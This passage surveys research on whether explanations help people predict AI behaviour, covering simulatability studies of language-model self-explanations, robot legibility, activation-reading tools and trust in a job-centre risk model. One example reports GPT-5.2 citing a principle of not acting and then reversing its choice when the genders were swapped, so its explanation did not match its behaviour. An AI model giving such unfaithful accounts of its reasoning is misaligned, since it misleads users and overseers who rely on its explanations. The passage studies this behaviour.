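The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants could see the weights and others couldn't. The versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

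People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. This is partly because the weights stayed on the screen while they guessed, so they could calculate the output. People who saw all eight weights made larger errors in predicting the model's outputs than the other groups.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused this mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

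Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and this almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. An operator who has learned exactly what makes the robot brake may similarly need a prompt to notice that the person walking in has no vest.

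### Whether language models' explanations help

People can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation is precise if such predictions are correct. Chen and colleagues found that precision was low, and that explanations people judged plausible were not more precise.

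Chen and colleagues' method had no comparison without explanations, so it couldn't show how much the explanations helped prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out another difficulty. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights. The follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the first explanation doesn't include.

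Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features in most of their datasets, such as two patients of different ages with otherwise identical symptoms. They collected 7,000 pairs from medicine, business and ethics. Five language models predicted how each of 18 models would answer the second case, with and without that model's explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated

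gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9/30, or 0.3.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

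Most of the gain did not depend on a model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 0.36 to 0.32 for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. They interpret this drop, which is consistent across families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, around nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings.

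People gained much less in Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). For each yes-or-no question, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a variation, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700.

The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled people, as when an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original question, the volunteers were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

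### Language models as stand-ins for people

Hong and Roth also had two language models make these predictions. On average, explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. These averages cover a wider set of questions than the volunteers answered, so they aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' 2 points. But on the questions that the volunteers also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Studies that replace people with language models may therefore provide little evidence of how much an explanation would help an operator.

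Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a further problem in tests of concept-based explanations. They asked language models to predict how a smaller model would classify texts, such as whether it would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The smaller model had misclassified half of the test texts. The language models scored above 70% on several datasets without seeing any explanations or examples of the smaller model's behaviour. Always predicting each text's correct label would have scored 50%, so the language models must have anticipated at least 40% of the mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled them.

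Adding explanations made little difference. One method described the concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Both led to the same average score of 0.712. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly classified the texts themselves and made little use of the explanations. The explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

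Replacing the labels with names such as "Class 1" can stop predictors from doing this, because they then have to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this change rewards a useless explanation. They invented a method whose only concept for each class was the class's real name. It beat every real method, although it showed only that "Class 1" meant "surgeon", not how the smaller model recognises surgeons. They recommend including such an explanation in these tests as a check, and using more of the model's mistakes as test cases.

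### What people infer from one correct answer

People usually predict what a machine will do without any explanation, by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the human generalisation function. They collected about 19,000 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. In each, a person learned whether one question had been answered correctly and said how this changed their expectations for another.

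The judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them. Inferring one ability from another often works when judging people. Somebody who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly add up a shopping bill. Language models' abilities don't necessarily go together in this way, so seeing a model solve the physics problem can make people too confident that it will add up the bill correctly.

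Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. Suppose a weak model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and makes obvious mistakes, so people give it only the ten easiest, and it gets them all right. A stronger model answers 85 correctly. Its answers impress people, so they give it 60 of the questions, and it gets six of those wrong. The error rate on the questions people choose to give the model rises from zero to 10%, even though the stronger model is better overall.

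Making a model more accurate therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to predict where it will fail. Engineers could reduce the problem by making the model succeed and fail where people expect it to, even if its internal concepts stayed unfamiliar.

### Making behaviour itself predictable

Roboticists have long tried to make movements easy to interpret. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, which is often the most direct path. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in a goal *G* after seeing part of a path is

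*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(path so far | *G*) × *P*(*G*)

A legible path raises this probability for the true goal as soon as possible. Suppose the warehouse robot is heading for one of two neighbouring aisles. The direct routes to both begin almost identically, so a person ahead can't tell which one it will take. If it swings wide to the left at the start, she can tell that it is going to the left aisle. The wider path is more legible but less predictable, because somebody who already knew the destination would expect the robot to go straight there.

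Legible motion could help the visitor in the grey jacket even if nobody knew about the vests. If the robot always slowed visibly long before it stopped, she could tell from its steady speed that it wasn't going to stop, and she could step aside. That would give her a few seconds' warning, but it wouldn't help the operators decide in advance whether the robot is safe around visitors.

Operating limits can help people forecast further ahead. Under a strict rule on vests, "it stops for people" remains a reliable prediction, but it is then hard to predict whether people will follow the rule.

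Within such limits, tests can give a numerical forecast. If the robot stops in all *n* independent trials, the operators can be 95% confident that its true failure rate *p* is below the value that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, they can put the rate below 1%. They don't need to understand the network to do this, but the figure applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as the tests, so 300 trials with workers in vests give no bound on the failure rate for visitors without vests.

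Testers can make separate forecasts for people with and without vests if they think to divide the scenes that way. Looking inside the network might suggest the division. It could also reveal a problem that ordinary tests would probably miss. In the cyclist tests with CW-Net, for example, the car stopped every time although its planner wasn't responding to the cyclist.

### What access to activations adds

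In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether tools that read a model's activations improve predictions of its behaviour. They first built a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 had to explain a function, "randomNum(max, min)", that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when its inputs are 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names seem to have caused it.

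Each experiment of this kind produced a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. Another AI agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

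None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models that the researchers studied. The result was the same when they replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when another AI system spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings to get more out of each tool. The researchers included developers of two of the tools, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

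The predictors did use the tools. The output sometimes helped, but about as often it misled them or lacked the relevant information. Both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question usually appeared in the output, but without a stated connection. In the natural language autoencoder's output, only 0.6% of the claims about effective edits came with an explicit statement that one caused the other. Predictors had to guess the cause from concepts that appeared together, much as the warehouse operators did.

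The result is limited in two ways. First, every claim already named a possible cause, so the predictors didn't have to think of one. These tools may be best at suggesting causes that nobody has considered, and the same kinds of tool had helped AI agents find motives that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Second, the predictors weren't allowed to change the activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions because they could come close to running the experiment itself, but an engineer with access to a model could use them.

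Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model can also test an edit directly. Direct testing is therefore a strong alternative to explanation whenever experiments are easy and safe. They also trained models on their experimental results to predict how edits would change the models' own answers. Training improved predictions on conversations from new sources and on a different kind of test, in which researchers had planted a hint in the prompt. Behavioural data therefore helped predict cases beyond those it came from, although a model that predicts itself might also be using its own internal information.

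### Confidence, trust and conflicting beliefs

Explanations can make people more confident without making their predictions much better. Hong and Roth's volunteers rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. With explanations, the average rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them in the counterfactual tests. Users' satisfaction with explanations is therefore poor evidence that they can predict what the machine will do.

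People's stated trust in a model can also differ from how they act. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. Most people would have done better to copy the model on ordinary apartments, but they needed to trust it less on the apartment with three bathrooms.

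Explanations may also conflict with what people already believe. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied this at a European public employment service between October 2019 and June 2020. A model estimated each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more, and a counsellor could accept or change its assessment. Counsellors in six job centres saw the assessment and the risk score, and those in three of the centres also saw the six features that had contributed most.

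The model tended to rate people with a college education as higher risk. The counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, because those who saw no explanations often rated graduates as lower risk than the model did. Wan and colleagues found that, among people the model rated as high risk, showing the explanation reduced the accuracy of counsellors' final assessments by about 10 percentage points more when college education was one of the features that raised the risk than in other cases. Most of this loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model.

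Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew the counsellors' attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant facts about the person. They inferred the counsellors' belief from the decisions the counsellors made rather than asking them. They also assigned explanations to whole job centres, and with only three centres in each group, local differences could have affected the result. Comparing cases with and without the conflicting feature reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because centres may also differ in how they treat graduates.

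The counsellors never had to predict the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped them do so, though they may well have. A counsellor who reads that college education raised somebody's risk learns something about how the model will rate the next graduate, but she can still make a worse decision because she is sure the model is wrong. The counsellors also received no feedback on how accurate their assessments were. Wan and colleagues suggest telling them where they and the model had each made mistakes, so they could learn when to change their minds and when to overrule the model.
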